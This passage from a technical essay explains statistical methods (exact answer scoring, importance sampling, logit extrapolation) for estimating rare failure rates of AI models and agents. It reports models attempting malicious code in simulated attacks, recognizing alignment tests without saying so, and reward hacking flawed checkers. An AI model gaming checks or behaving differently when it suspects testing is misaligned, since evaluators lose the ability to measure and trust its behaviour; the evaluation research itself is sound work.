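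The AISI study of simulated attacks has both problems. In 89% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra stated that its tool results were fabricated, and in 32% it tried to deliver malicious code. A model that treats its targets as unreal may attack more readily than it would in real use, so the 32% could be too high. The rates for the later Anthropic models may instead be too low. These models attacked far less often than Mythos 5, but they also suspected much more often that their alignment (whether they behave as their developers intend) was being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues say that they cannot tell how much of the drop is due to better alignment. The same uncertainty applies to the 300 clean runs of Opus 5.5, and the 3% upper bound on its failure rate does not account for it.

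Discarding every run in which the reasoning mentions a test would miss many runs where the model recognized the test, because models often don't mention it. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), cites AISI's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, in which the model correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in 2% of its runs in the attack study, yet it identified the purpose 45% of the time when the researchers asked. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic itself thinks its models may recognize tests more consistently than current measurements show. The remaining runs are also not a random sample. A run with long, careful reasoning is probably more likely both to mention the test and to avoid the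 failure, so discarding such runs would raise the estimated failure rate.

AISI built a more realistic test, a simulated workplace in which the model acts as a coding agent inside an AI company. AISI found that models considered whether they were being tested substantially less often there than in the standard version of the same tool. According to Infobae, OpenAI warns that inconsistent tool results can reveal even a simulation based on real conversations, and that a setting realistic enough for one generation of models may not be realistic enough for the next.

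A comparison with real use, like the one by Hsu and Arnesen, measures the gap directly. It is practical when the behavior is common. The cleanup agent fails once in 323 runs, so even a rough comparison would need thousands of real cases that resemble the test, each reliably judged.

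## Sampling the reasoning and scoring the final answer exactly

Counting failures records only whether each run failed. In the database example, a run that plans the shortcut but happens to leave the table intact counts as zero, the same as a run with a careful plan, although it came much closer to failing. A tester who can compute the probability of the failing action after each plan can capture this difference. They sample the reasoning as before, but record that probability instead of sampling an answer.

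### The estimator and its variance

The tester lets the model generate a trace $z_i$ and then applies exact scoring to the failing answer, with the trace in the input. This gives $g(z_i)=p(F\mid x,z_i)$, the failure probability given that trace. The estimate is the average over $n$ traces:

$$\tilde p=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}g(z_i),\qquad \mathbb{E}[g(z)]=\sum_z p(z\mid x)\,p(F\mid x,z)=p.$$

Like counting, this is unbiased. To compare the variances, let $X$ be one if a run fails and zero otherwise. Given the trace, $X$ is one with probability $g(z)$, so the law of total variance gives

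$$\underbrace{p(1-p)}_{\operatorname{Var}(X)}=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[g(z)(1-g(z))]}_{\text{chance left after the reasoning}}+\underbrace{\operatorname{Var}(g(z))}_{\text{differences between traces}}.$$

The variance of counting includes both terms, while scoringَ's includes only the second. Because the first term cannot be negative, the variance of scoring, $\operatorname{Var}(\tilde p)=\operatorname{Var}(g(z))/n$, is never larger than that of counting, $p(1-p)/n$. The two are equal only if every trace leads to failure with probability zero or one. *MMR1* (2025), a paper on training models to reason about images, uses the same split for correct and incorrect answers.

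Statisticians call this step Rao-Blackwellization, or conditional Monte Carlo. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) use it to train reasoning models in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*. They sample a reasoning trace, insert the reference answer from the dataset, and use the model's probability of producing that answer after the trace as the reward, so they don't need to sample an answer and check it. They prove that if only one string is correct, the training signal is the same on average as with sampled and checked answers, and its variance is no higher. A tester can do the same with a failing answer in place of the correct one. This also avoids a judge's false positives, because the tester chooses the failing answer in advance.

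### What the gain depends on

Suppose that deleting the wrong table takes one short command, which the tester can score after every plan. The score is 0.0001 after a careful plan and 0.3 after a shortcut, so

$$\operatorname{Var}(g)=0.99\times0.0001^2+0.01\times0.3^2-0.003099^2\approx0.00089.$$

The variance of counting is 0.00309 per run, about 3.5 times as much. An error of 10% now takes about 9,270 traces instead of 32,168 runs. (The tester has to average the probabilities themselves, since averaging their logarithms gives only a lower bound, here 0.00011.)

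If 0.3% of plans instead led to the deletion with certainty, and all others led to it with probability 0.0001, the marginal failure probability would still be 0.0031. But the variance of the scores would be 0.00299, only 3% below that of counting failures in sampled answers. The reduction is small because a plan that is certain to lead to the deletion gets a score of one, and an answer sampled after that plan would also count as one failure.

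The general rule follows from the same algebra. If $\bar g$ is the average score over the traces of runs that end in failure, then scoring divides the variance by

$$\frac{1-p}{\bar g-p}\approx\frac{1}{\bar g}\quad\text{for rare failures.}$$

In the original example $\bar g$ is 0.29, and in the altered one it is 0.97. A tester who has a few failed runs can therefore predict the gain by scoring each failing action after its own trace. Scores around 0.01 would mean a gain of about 100, and scores around 0.9 would mean almost no gain. An investigator with the full log of one incident can compute one such score, which is a rough guide.

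Scoring the final answer exactly does not make rare plans appear more often. In 300 traces from the original example, there is a 4.9% chance that none contains the shortcut. If that happens, every score is 0.0001, so the estimate is 31 times too low and its apparent standard error is zero.

### How early reasoning models settle on an answer

The method helps only if the answer is still undecided when the reasoning ends. Researchers usually study this by cutting the reasoning short, inserting the marker that ends it, and forcing the model to answer. On exam-style questions, they mostly find that the answer is settled well before the reasoning would have ended.

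Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, made models answer mathematics, logic and science problems after each sentence of their reasoning. Confidence tended to jump in a single sentence and then stay high. The jump came after 13–23% of the trace for gemma-4-26B and after 43–68% for gpt-oss-20b. But they kept only traces in which reasoning raised the model's confidence in the correct answer by at least 0.5, which removes many of the traces that end undecided. Those are the traces where exact scoring would help, so the results probably overstate how settled answers usually are.

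*How Much Thinking is Enough?* (Zhai, Yan and colleagues, 2026) found that four reasoning models could lose the last 61–93% of their steps on mathematics problems and still give the correct answer. The study measured only traces that had led to correct answers, so it is weak evidence about failures. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) reports that five models wrote 41–52% of their reasoning tokens after first reaching their final answer. The closest evidence on mistakes comes from questions about images. *The Image Still Has a Say* (2026) reports that the wrong option took the lead within the first quarter of the reasoning, on average, and kept it to the end.

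How early a model's final answer can be predicted depends on the difficulty of the question. In *Reasoning Theater* (2026), Boppana, Ma and colleagues could predict the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B early for easy recall questions, but on hard graduate-level science questions the accuracy of forced answers started near chance and rose gradually. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) found almost no early commitment in two small Qwen 2.5 models on school mathematics. After the first step, the models could answer fewer than 5% of the problems they eventually solved.

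Some of this work reads the answer from the network's internal values instead of forcing the model to answer, but these readouts can be misleading. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) did not reproduce early commitment in a 7-billion-parameter model. Just before the model first mentioned an option that it later rejected, the readout identified that option 79% of the time and the final answer only 30% of the time. The readout may have detected what the model was about to write rather than its decision. However, it processed only 64 tokens at a time, so it was weaker than the one Boppana and colleagues used.

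The most relevant results for agents concern tool choice. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (Datta, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared the answer a model gave before any reasoning with the answers it was forced to give after each sentence of reasoning. Across six model configurations, the chosen tool never changed in 87–99% of cases, while numerical answers stayed the same in only 8–31%. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's internal values, before it wrote any reasoning, could sometimes be used to predict whether it would call a tool. Altering those values reversed the decision in 7–79% of examples, depending on the model and test, so they probably help cause it.

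If harmful actions behave like tool choices, scoring will gain little over counting. But most of these experiments track the model's most likely answer, which a rare failure usually isn't. In the database example, the model is more likely to leave the table intact after either kind of plan. A forced-answer experiment could therefore record no change in the answer, even though the plan changes the risk 3,000-fold.

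Chan, Yong and Bach (2025), in *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, trained a simple classifier on a model's internal activations to predict whether it would comply with a harmful request. The classifier's F1 score, which balances false alarms against misses, rose from about 50 out of 100 with none of the reasoning to 75–80 with all of it. In some traces the model called the request illegal but then gave a harmful reply, and the reverse also happened. The remaining errors could mean that the same finished reasoning can lead to either outcome, or that the classifier was poor. To tell these apart, a tester would have to sample many replies from the same finished trace.

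### Which answers a tester can score

Scoring requires token probabilities for an answer that the tester supplies after a reasoning trace. An investigator who has the weights can generate new traces and use them to estimate the answer's marginal probability, even if the trace from the incident is hidden.

The inserted answer must also consist of the same tokens the model would have produced. Tokenizers can join the last character before an answer to the answer's first character, so the same text can split into different tokens. Zhou, Liu and colleagues avoid this by ending each trace just before the closing bracket of the tag that introduces the answer.

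If a short list of answers counts as the failure, the tester adds up their scores after each trace. Each entry must be a complete answer, including its end marker, or the probabilities may overlap. When the list is too long for this, the tester can score one entry picked at random and multiply by the length of the list, $N$. The alternative is to sample an answer and check whether it is on the list. In *Variational Reasoning for Language Models*, Zhou and colleagues show that the worst-case variances after a given trace are

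$$(N-1)\,g^2\ \text{ for scoring a random entry},\qquad g(1-g)\ \text{ for sampling an answer}.$$

After a careful plan, where $g$ is 0.0001, the worst-case variance of random scoring with 1,000 entries is a tenth of sampling's. After a shortcut, where $g$ is 0.3, it is over 400 times sampling's. Sampling is the safer choice here because the shortcuts cause most of the failures.

Zhou and colleagues sample several answers after each trace. This also works for failures that nobody can list, because a judge can read the sampled answers. With $m$ answers per trace, the variance per trace is

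$$\operatorname{Var}(g)+\frac{\mathbb{E}[g(1-g)]}{m}.$$

Sampling ten answers per plan would reduce the variance in the original database example by a factor of 2.8, compared with 3.5 for exact scoring. The tester must be able to restart the model at the end of a trace, but does not need token probabilities. The extra samples can take little compute because an answer is often much shorter than the reasoning before it.

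### One string in place of many harmful answers

The forecasting method that scores one handcrafted bad reply in place of all of them comes from *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025). Jones and colleagues used this shortcut for most of their tests on dangerous chemicals and biological agents. Their aim was to predict, from a few hundred or thousand prompts, how risky the worst prompt would be among tens of thousands. They used three measures of a prompt's risk:

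| Measure | What it requires | How it differs from the chance of a harmful reply |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of one fixed harmful sentence | One pass of the model | Misses every other wording |
| Probability of a key word in that sentence, given the words before it | One pass, and a user able to supply the start of the reply | Assumes that the model has already begun to comply |
| Share of sampled replies that contain the key word | 100 to 500 samples per prompt | Depends on the key word being a good sign of harm |

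Jones and colleagues give the example of a sentence that names two household products which together produce a toxic gas. Swapping the two names leaves the instructions just as harmful, but the fixed-sentence score doesn't count the swapped version. The underestimate grows quickly with the length of the reply. If a harmful reply has 50 tokens at 0.5 nats each, there are in effect $e^{25}$, or about 70 billion, equally likely wordings, and the score of one wording is too low by that factor.

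The factor also varies, so the scores may not rank prompts or models correctly. Training that makes a model avoid one particular sentence would lower its score, even if the model still gave the same instructions in other words. The key-word measure can instead be too high. It is close to one if the model starts the sentence only once in a million replies but then almost always adds the key word.

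Jones and colleagues chose the quick measures to test their forecasting method, and repeated part of the work with sampled replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku. The forecasts of the worst prompt's risk were also fairly accurate for the sampled replies, with an average error of 0.17 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 1.5. This supports the forecasting method, but does not make the fixed-sentence probabilities good estimates of harm.

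Jones and colleagues' tests of power-seeking and self-preservation do not have this problem, because each question had only two possible answers and they wanted to measure the probability of the bad one. They caution that a model's answers to such questions may not reflect how it behaves on open-ended prompts.

### Why skipping the reasoning gives a different quantity

The score with the reasoning skipped is the value of $g$ for the empty trace, while the marginal is the average of $g$ over the traces the model produces. More computation therefore does not bring the two closer.

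Zhou, Liu and colleagues found that turning on the thinking mode of Qwen3-1.7B raised its accuracy on mathematics questions from 64.4% to 76.4% but lowered it on engineering questions from 35.9% to 27.0%. The model could still work through a problem in its reply when the mode was off, so this is a milder comparison than one with a model forced to answer immediately.

The empty trace removes all randomness from the reasoning, and *From Noisy Traces to Stable Gradients* (2025) mixes it into a training method for this reason. The paper found that tokens in the trace were less predictable than tokens in the answer, with an average negative log-probability 1.15 to 1.73 times as high. Some bias can be acceptable in training if it makes the updates more stable, but in a failure estimate the bias could be of any size. The empty-trace score may still help predict which models will exploit a flaw.

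### Scoring an agent's next action

For an agent, exact scoring covers only the next action. Let $V(h_{t+1})$ be the prefix failure probability at the start of the next step. After the reasoning at step $t$, the chance that the run ends in failure is

$$P(F\mid h_t,z_t)=\sum_a p(a\mid h_t,z_t)\sum_o e(o\mid h_t,a)\,V(h_{t+1}).$$

Exact scoring supplies only the first factor. If an action completes the failure by itself, the inner sum for that action is one, and the tester needs only the action's score. For every other action, the tester has to sample the tool result and continue the run.

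Suppose the cleanup agent first queries the database for unused tables. Before the query returns, the tester cannot compute the chance of a wrong deletion without knowing how often the query times out and what the agent does next in each case. Once the result is in and the agent has finished reasoning about it, the tester can score the deletion command. If the database might refuse the command, the score is the probability that the agent attempts the deletion, and the tester needs the database's response to know whether the table was deleted.

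When the failure could happen at any step, the tester can score the failing action at each step before letting the agent act, and add up the scores until the run fails or ends. Each score is the chance of failing at that step if the run has not already failed, so the total is an unbiased estimate of the failure rate. If no run's total can exceed one, the variance is no higher than that of counting failures. With many risky steps the total can exceed one, and this guarantee no longer holds.

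*The Weakest Link* (2026) uses a similar method in training. It replaces the sampled reward for the next token with the exact average reward over the vocabulary, given the text so far, and proves that this does not increase the variance at that step. The text so far is still sampled. Similarly, if an agent deletes the wrong table mainly after a rare timeout, the tester still needs enough runs for that timeout to occur.

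## Sampling from a more failure-prone model and correcting for it

Exact scoring doesn't make rare plans appear more often, so a tester still needs hundreds of traces from the cleanup agent to see the shortcut plan more than a few times. Importance sampling avoids this problem by running a different model, the proposal model, which fails more often than the model under study. The tester then multiplies each failure by an importance weight that corrects for the change of model. If the proposal model takes a failing path 25 times as often as the model under study, each failure on that path counts as 1/25 of a failure.

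### Weights for whole trajectories

Let $Q(\tau\mid x)$ be the probability of a trajectory under the proposal. Multiplying and dividing by it leaves the marginal failure probability unchanged:

$$p=\sum_{\tau\in F}P(\tau\mid x)=\sum_{\tau\in F}Q(\tau\mid x)\,w(\tau),\qquad w(\tau)=\frac{P(\tau\mid x)}{Q(\tau\mid x)}.$$

The tester draws $n$ trajectories from the proposal and averages $w(\tau_i)X_i$, where $X_i$ is one for a failure and zero otherwise. This average is an unbiased estimate of the original model's failure rate if the proposal can produce every failing trajectory that the original model can.

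The weight appears to require the probability of every tool result, which nobody can calculate for a live database. But if both models meet the same environment, the environment factors are the same in $P$ and $Q$, and they cancel:

$$w(\tau)=\prod_{t=1}^{n_\tau}\frac{p(z_t,a_t\mid h_t)\;e(o_t\mid h_t,a_t)}{q(z_t,a_t\mid h_t)\;e(o_t\mid h_t,a_t)}=\prod_{t=1}^{n_\tau}\frac{p(z_t,a_t\mid h_t)}{q(z_t,a_t\mid h_t)}.$$

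Here $n_\tau$ is the number of steps in the run. Only the model's own tokens contribute to the weight, so a tester doesn't need to know the probability of a timeout or of a web page's contents. Angell and colleagues give the same result for conversations, where the user's messages contribute no factors. A long reasoning trace adds many factors to the product, one for each token.

The cancellation fails if the environment treats the two models differently. For example, the proposal might run so slowly that more database sessions expire. A tester can also change the environment on purpose, but then has to correct for that too, which requires knowing the real probabilities. If queries time out 1% of the time in real use and 50% of the time in the test, each timeout multiplies the weight by 0.02 and each successful query multiplies it by 1.98.

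To compute the weights, the tester needs the probability of every sampled token, including reasoning tokens, under both models and their samplers. If the proposal's sampler discards unlikely tokens, it may be unable to produce some of the original model's failures.

### The cleanup agent with more shortcuts

Suppose the proposal plans the shortcut in 50% of runs instead of 1%, and otherwise behaves like the original agent. A run with a shortcut has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, and a run with a careful plan has a weight of 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. The average is still correct:

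$$0.5\times0.3\times0.02+0.5\times0.0001\times1.98=0.003099.$$

The variance per run is 0.000246, about 12.5 times less than for counting failures in the original agent. Getting the error down to 10% now takes about 2,570 runs instead of 32,168. The tester can reduce the number of runs further by scoring the deletion command after each plan, as in the previous section, and weighting the score. Every shortcut then contributes 0.006 and every careful plan 0.000198, and 88 traces are enough for the same error.

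Yang and colleagues split the variance in a way that shows what makes a good proposal. If $r$ is the proposal's failure rate, then

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat p)=\frac{p^2}{n}\left[\frac{1-r}{r}+\frac{\chi^2}{r}\right].$$

The chi-square divergence $\chi^2$ measures how unevenly the proposal amplifies the different failing paths. It is zero if every failing path becomes more common by the same factor. For plain counting, $r = p$ and $\chi^2 = 0$, so the bracket is 322. For the 50% proposal, $r = 0.15$ and the bracket is 5.7 + 20.0 = 25.7. Most of the remaining variance comes from uneven amplification (the 20.0 term), because the proposal makes failures after a shortcut 50 times as common and failures after a careful plan half as common.

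A proposal that fails more often can therefore be worse. If it planned the shortcut in 99% of runs, its failure rate would nearly double to 0.297, but the variance would be 3.2 times that of plain counting, because the few failures after careful plans would each have a weight of 99. The best share of shortcuts is about 36%, which gives a variance 13.6 times lower than that of counting. Li, Reimann and colleagues (2026) warn in *Beyond exponential tilting*, a mathematical paper on rare events, that a poor proposal can even make the variance infinite.

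In theory, a perfect proposal would produce only failures and keep their relative probabilities the same as in the original model. Every sample would then have a weight of exactly $p$, so one run would give $p$. But building this proposal requires knowing $p$ and all the ways the model can fail.

Missing a way to fail is more dangerous than amplifying one too much. If the proposal never plans the shortcut, every run has a weight of 0.99 and the estimate settles at 0.99 × 0.0001, or about 0.0001, which is 31 times too low. The weights are all equal, and the apparent standard error shrinks as usual. The only warning sign is that the average weight is 0.99 instead of 1, and nobody would notice that difference among the widely scattered weights of a real experiment.

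A proposal that plans the shortcut once in 100,000 runs meets the condition for an unbiased estimate, but it is hardly more useful. Out of 1,000 estimates from 1,000 runs each, about 997 would include no failed shortcut and would put the failure probability at 0. The other three would include one failed shortcut, with a weight of 1,000, and would put the probability at about 1. The estimates average out to the correct value, but nearly all of them are far too low.

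### Why long traces break the method

The example gives every shortcut plan the same weight, but in practice the weight depends on the exact wording of the trace. The weight is the product of the probability ratios of all the tokens, so small differences compound. Suppose the logarithm of each token's ratio varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.1. Over 2,000 tokens, the log weight then has a standard deviation of 4.5. A trace one standard deviation above the middle has about 90 times the weight of a trace in the middle, even if both contain the same plan, so a few traces end up determining the whole estimate.

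Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, worked out how many samples this takes. For a rare event, they compare the proposal with the original model's distribution over failing paths. The comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average log ratio between the two:

$$D=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim P(\cdot\mid x,F)}\left[\log\frac{P(\tau\mid x,F)}{Q(\tau\mid x)}\right],\qquad n\approx e^{D}.$$

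They prove that about $e^D$ samples are necessary and sufficient if the log ratio does not vary too much between failing paths. With far fewer samples, the estimate is very likely to be too low.

The divergence adds up over tokens. Suppose it averages 0.01 nats per token, meaning that on failing paths the proposal gives each token a probability about 1% lower than the perfect proposal would. Over a trace of 2,000 tokens, $D$ is 20 nats, and the tester needs about $e^{20}$ samples, or 5 × 10<sup>8</sup>.

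The same formula covers plain counting, where the original model is its own proposal. In that case $D$ is $\ln(1/p)$ whatever the trace length, so $e^D$ is $1/p$, or 323 for the cleanup agent. A different proposal helps only if its divergence over the whole trace is below $\ln(1/p)$, which leaves little room for error at each token when the trace is long.

| Failure probability | Divergence at which counting is as good | Per token, 2,000-token trace | Per token, 10,000-token trace |
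|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 323 | 5.8 nats | 0.0029 | 0.0006 |
| 1 in a million | 13.8 nats | 0.0069 | 0.0014 |
| 1 in a billion | 20.7 nats | 0.0104 | 0.0021 |

Importance sampling can work over long random paths when the problem has a simple structure. Li, Reimann and colleagues used 100,000 simulated paths, each with 4,000 random inputs, to estimate a probability of about 10<sup>−203</sup> in a two-variable physical model. They could calculate the most likely path to the rare event and the shape of the event's boundary near that path. A proposal distribution centered on that path alone still needed more and more samples as the event became rarer. Nobody has comparable information about the ways a reasoning model can fail.

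### Effective sample size

Testers often check their weights by computing an effective sample size. For the failing runs, it is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_iX_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2X_i}.$$

The effective sample size equals the number of failures if they all have the same weight, and is close to one if a single failure has nearly all the weight. With enough samples, its ratio to the number of failures approaches $1/(1+\chi^2)$. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) also uses $1+\chi^2$ to give necessary and sufficient sample sizes.

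A low effective sample size is a good reason to distrust an estimate, but a high one is weak evidence that the estimate is right. With the 50% proposal, the effective sample size is 25% of the number of failures in the long run. However, a batch of 1,000 runs has about 150 failures, and in 95% of such batches none of them follows a careful plan. All the weights are then 0.02, and the effective sample size is 100% of the number of failures. The estimate is only slightly off, because the missing failures make up 3% of the total. But the percentage would be just as high if the proposal missed the shortcut, which causes 97% of the failures.

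Yang and colleagues also say, in general terms, that the observed weights give no information about failing paths that the proposal has not produced. Chatterjee and Diaconis similarly object to the usual standard error because it is computed from the same samples and can be small when the estimate is far off.

### Mixing and switching

One way to limit the damage from a poor proposal is to take some of the runs from the original model. If a share $\alpha$ of the runs comes from the original and the rest from the proposal, the weight of every run becomes

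$$w(\tau)=\frac{P(\tau\mid x)}{\alpha P(\tau\mid x)+(1-\alpha)Q(\tau\mid x)}\le\frac{1}{\alpha}.$$

If half of the runs come from the original model and half from the proposal, no weight can exceed 2, however long the trace, so the variance is at most about twice that of plain counting. If the proposal was already good, the mixture also at most roughly doubles the variance of using the proposal alone. If the proposal never plans the shortcut, the estimate would no longer be wrong, because the original model would still plan it in 1% of its runs, but it would be no better than counting.

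Angell and colleagues mix the two models at every token instead of once per run. The proposal can then also produce everything the original can, and it is closer to the original than it would be without mixing. The limit of $1/\alpha$ now applies to each token's weight, and these weights multiply, so for 20 tokens and an equal mix the total weight could reach 2<sup>20</sup>, about a million.

They also switch back to the original model after the first tokens. After the switch, the two probabilities are equal, so every later factor in the weight is one. A 2,000-token trace with a switch after 50 tokens has only 50 factors that can vary. The drawback is that, after those 50 tokens, the failure occurs only as often as it would when the original model continues from them. Switching early works well if the opening of the trace largely decides the outcome, as it would for a cleanup agent that commits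 to a plan in its first sentence.

If the agent instead goes wrong after a timeout mid-run, amplifying the opening does not help. The tester could use the original model up to the timeout and the proposal only for the reasoning that follows. The weight would then depend only on that reasoning, but the tester would still have to wait for a timeout or cause one.

### Results for single chat replies

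Angell and colleagues built a family of proposals from each model they studied. Three settings controlled how strongly the proposal differed from the original model, how much of the original to mix in, and when to switch back to it. They used 10% of the harmful requests to choose the combination of settings with the smallest estimated divergence from the perfect proposal, then used it for all requests to that model.

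With 1,000 samples per request, most of their estimates agreed with reference rates from 10,000 ordinary samples. They report needing 10 to 20 times fewer samples than counting failures directly, and say 500 are enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. A batch of 500 ordinary replies would contain a failure that rare only 5% of the time. The method also worked for sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and invented facts, each tested on 20 harmless questions, and helped most where these behaviors were rare.

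The comparison left out requests for which none of the 10,000 ordinary replies was harmful, so it provides little evidence about probabilities well below one in 10,000. The estimate of 10<sup>−7</sup> for the request about xenophobic attitudes is therefore unchecked. If the proposal missed some ways of answering that request harmfully, the true probability could be much higher.

For a reasoning model, Angell and colleagues propose computing the same weight over the trace and the answer together, even when the judge sees only the answer. This formula is untested, and its variance still grows with length, as does that of the formula for longer conversations.

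### A test on reasoning traces

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tried using importance sampling to estimate how often the reasoning model GPT-OSS-20b engages in reward hacking, which means passing an automatic check by exploiting a flaw in it instead of solving the problem. Each coding problem came with a flawed checker, a hint about the flaw, and a second checker without the flaw. A solution counted as an exploit if it passed the flawed checker and failed the second one.

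The researchers trained the model on some kinds of exploit and saved copies during training, each with a higher exploit rate than the last. They tested these copies on other kinds. To estimate the exploit rate, they inserted the opening words of a reasoning trace that tended to lead to an exploit and let the model under study continue. This is the switching method, with a weight that covers only the inserted opening.

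The openings came from a donor, a second copy of GPT-OSS-20b that exploited more often. The researchers gave it extra training on solutions only, hoping its reasoning would remain natural to the original model. They compared the estimates with counts from ordinary runs, using 64 attempts per problem for the earlier copies.

| Copy of the model (training step) | Importance-sampling estimate | Counted exploit rate | Error |
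|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000000003 | 0.00029 | 97,000 times too low |
| 6 | 0.00005 | 0.0030 | 60 times too low |
| 15 | 0.00000005 | 0.0045 | 90,000 times too low |
| 25 | 0.00031 | 0.011 | 35 times too low |
| 44 | 0.012 | 0.066 | 5.5 times too low |
| 76 | 1.4 | 0.35 | 4 times too high |
| 100 | 1.1 | 0.44 | 2.5 times too high |
| 228 | 1.1 | 0.61 | 1.8 times too high |

(The ratios that EleutherAI prints for steps 6 and 25 are ten times smaller than its own estimates and counts imply.)

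The early estimates are about two to five orders of magnitude too low. They also fluctuate while the counted rate rises steadily, because each depends on only one to ten successful exploits with very different weights. The counted rate at step 1 is uncertain, since it comes from two exploits in about 10,000 attempts, but this cannot explain a 97,000-fold error. The last three estimates exceed one, which is impossible for a probability. The importance-sampling formula does not limit the weights, so a few heavily weighted samples can push an estimate above one.

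Both the source and the length of the opening made a large difference. At step 1, five-word openings from the donor led to exploits 4.1% of the time and had an average log-probability of −15.8 under the model under study. Openings of the same length by Claude Sonnet 4.6 led to exploits 0.5% of the time and had an average log-probability of −28.8. Going by these averages, the model under study was about 440,000 times less likely to write the Sonnet openings than the donor's. Longer donor openings led to exploits more often, reaching 18.6% at 100 words, but their average log-probability fell to −145.9. The two models' probabilities can also differ more over a longer opening.

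EleutherAI then examined the ordinary runs that ended in exploits and found why the early estimates were so low. At step 6, three out of four exploits came after reasoning that contained no words such as "exploit", "cheat" or "bypass", and at step 15, 62.5% did. In these cases the model had reasoned harmlessly and happened to write code that exploited the flaw. The inserted openings made deliberate exploits more likely, so they missed the way most early failures happened. By step 44, only 16.7% of exploits lacked such words, and the estimates were much closer. Searching for words is a crude test, because a model can plan an exploit without using any of them, but the change over training is large.

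This is the missing-shortcut problem in a real model, but here the overlooked failures followed innocent-looking reasoning. The equivalent for the cleanup agent would be amplifying the shortcut when most wrong deletions came from careful plans that contained an error. Someone designing a proposal from the log of one alarming incident could easily make this mistake.

The trend in the estimates was more useful than their size. EleutherAI used the early copies to predict which kinds of exploit would later exceed a rate of 10%, ranking them by how fast the estimates rose. It scored the rankings by AUC, the chance that a case where the exploit emerged ranks above one where it did not, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. The donor method scored 0.90 at the earlier of two cutoffs and 1.00 at the later one.

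EleutherAI acknowledges that the task was easy. Eight of the ten cases where the exploit did not emerge came from models trained on unrelated data, so the method mostly had to distinguish a model being trained to exploit from models that were not. Only two cases tested whether it could identify exploits that would stay rare in the exploit-trained model, which is closer to what a developer would need to know.

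EleutherAI also tried scoring example exploits with the reasoning skipped. In this experiment, the scores ranked the cases no better than guessing, with an AUC of 0.50 at the first cutoff and 0.45 at the second, so they did not help estimate a probability either.

### Training a proposal for one failure

Yang and colleagues train a separate proposal for each failure event. Their method, iterative unalignment, alternates between sampling from the current proposal and adjusting it. One part of the training objective makes the event more common, and another penalizes the proposal for moving away from the original model. The penalty increases when the effective sample size falls too low.

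They tested the method on events whose probabilities they could estimate accurately by other means, mainly the appearance of one particular token in a short text. To get these reference values, they added up the token's exact probability at each step of ordinary runs until it appeared, much as a tester can score a failing action step by step. The reference values had a relative error of about 1%, even for events with a probability near one in a billion.

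For ten events with probabilities of 10<sup>−8</sup> to 10<sup>−7</sup> in 50-token outputs from GPT-2 Small, the method needed about 1,100 samples on average to get 95% of estimates within a factor of ten. Plain counting needed about 92 million. The method took an average of 37 minutes on one graphics processor, including the time to train the proposal, compared with 24.5 days for counting. Estimates within a factor of ten are rough, but they can still distinguish a probability of one in a billion from one in a million.

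Training takes so much computing time that the method is wasteful for more common events. One test event, the appearance of three words in a given order, had a probability of 0.0026, close to the cleanup agent's failure rate. Iterative unalignment needed 12 times fewer samples than counting but about 59 times more computing time. The balance could be different for an agent whose runs are slow, because each run avoided would save more time, but the runs needed for training would also take longer.

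The method helped less when an event could happen in many ways. For the rarest event that required three words in order, it needed 2,090 times fewer samples than counting. For an event that allowed similar words in any order, it needed 196 times fewer, although that event was also about three times more common. The proposal has to cover every order, and real failures usually allow many more variations.

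The method also needs a training signal that improves gradually, because "the agent deleted the wrong table" is almost always false at first. Yang and colleagues suggest basing the signal on a step that the failure requires, such as issuing a delete command. Including harmless cases only wastes samples, but if the signal leaves out some of the paths to failure, the penalty cannot restore them. Yang and colleagues tested only outputs of 50 tokens or fewer.

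### Estimating without token weights

Some methods avoid the product of token ratios and the problems it causes. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, sample from an altered version of the original distribution that makes texts with a high or low score more likely, such as texts that are hard to read. They cut a text at a random point, have the original model rewrite the rest, and accept or reject the result based on its score. After many rounds, the texts follow the altered distribution. The weights depend only on the score and on constants that the method estimates, because the original model's token probabilities cancel out.

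They demonstrated this on an 8-million-parameter story generator. The score has to measure how close the text is to the rare event, or it can't guide the rewriting. Yang and colleagues compared the rewriting method with their own, iterative unalignment, on five single-token events. The rewriting method's estimate was accurate for an event with a probability of 6 × 10<sup>−4</sup> and about 35% too low for one at 10<sup>−5</sup>, but the method never found the three rarer events. Iterative unalignment was within 36% on all five and used less computing time. Yang and colleagues did not tune the rewriting method for each event, so it might do better with tuning.

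Logit path extrapolation estimates the failure rate without weighting the samples. It combines the original model with a more failure-prone version by averaging their logits, the raw scores that determine the token probabilities. A setting $\alpha$ controls the mix, from 0 for the failure-prone version to 1 for the original. The tester counts failures at several settings where they are common enough to observe, plots the logarithm of the failure rate against $\alpha$, and extends a straight line to $\alpha=1$. The tester fits the line only to rates below 50%, because the trend flattens as failure becomes nearly certain.

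The length of a trace has no direct effect on this calculation because the tester never computes the probability of a trace. A combined model could also act as an agent in an ordinary environment, but the published test covers only chat replies by Qwen 3 4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, to 200 harmful requests. The task was to predict which requests with no harmful reply in 100 attempts would produce at least one in 100,000. The method matched plain counting while using up to 30 times fewer runs, and it did better than importance sampling. Each run takes about twice the usual computation because both versions process every token. The test measured how well the method sorted the requests, which is easier than estimating each probability accurately.

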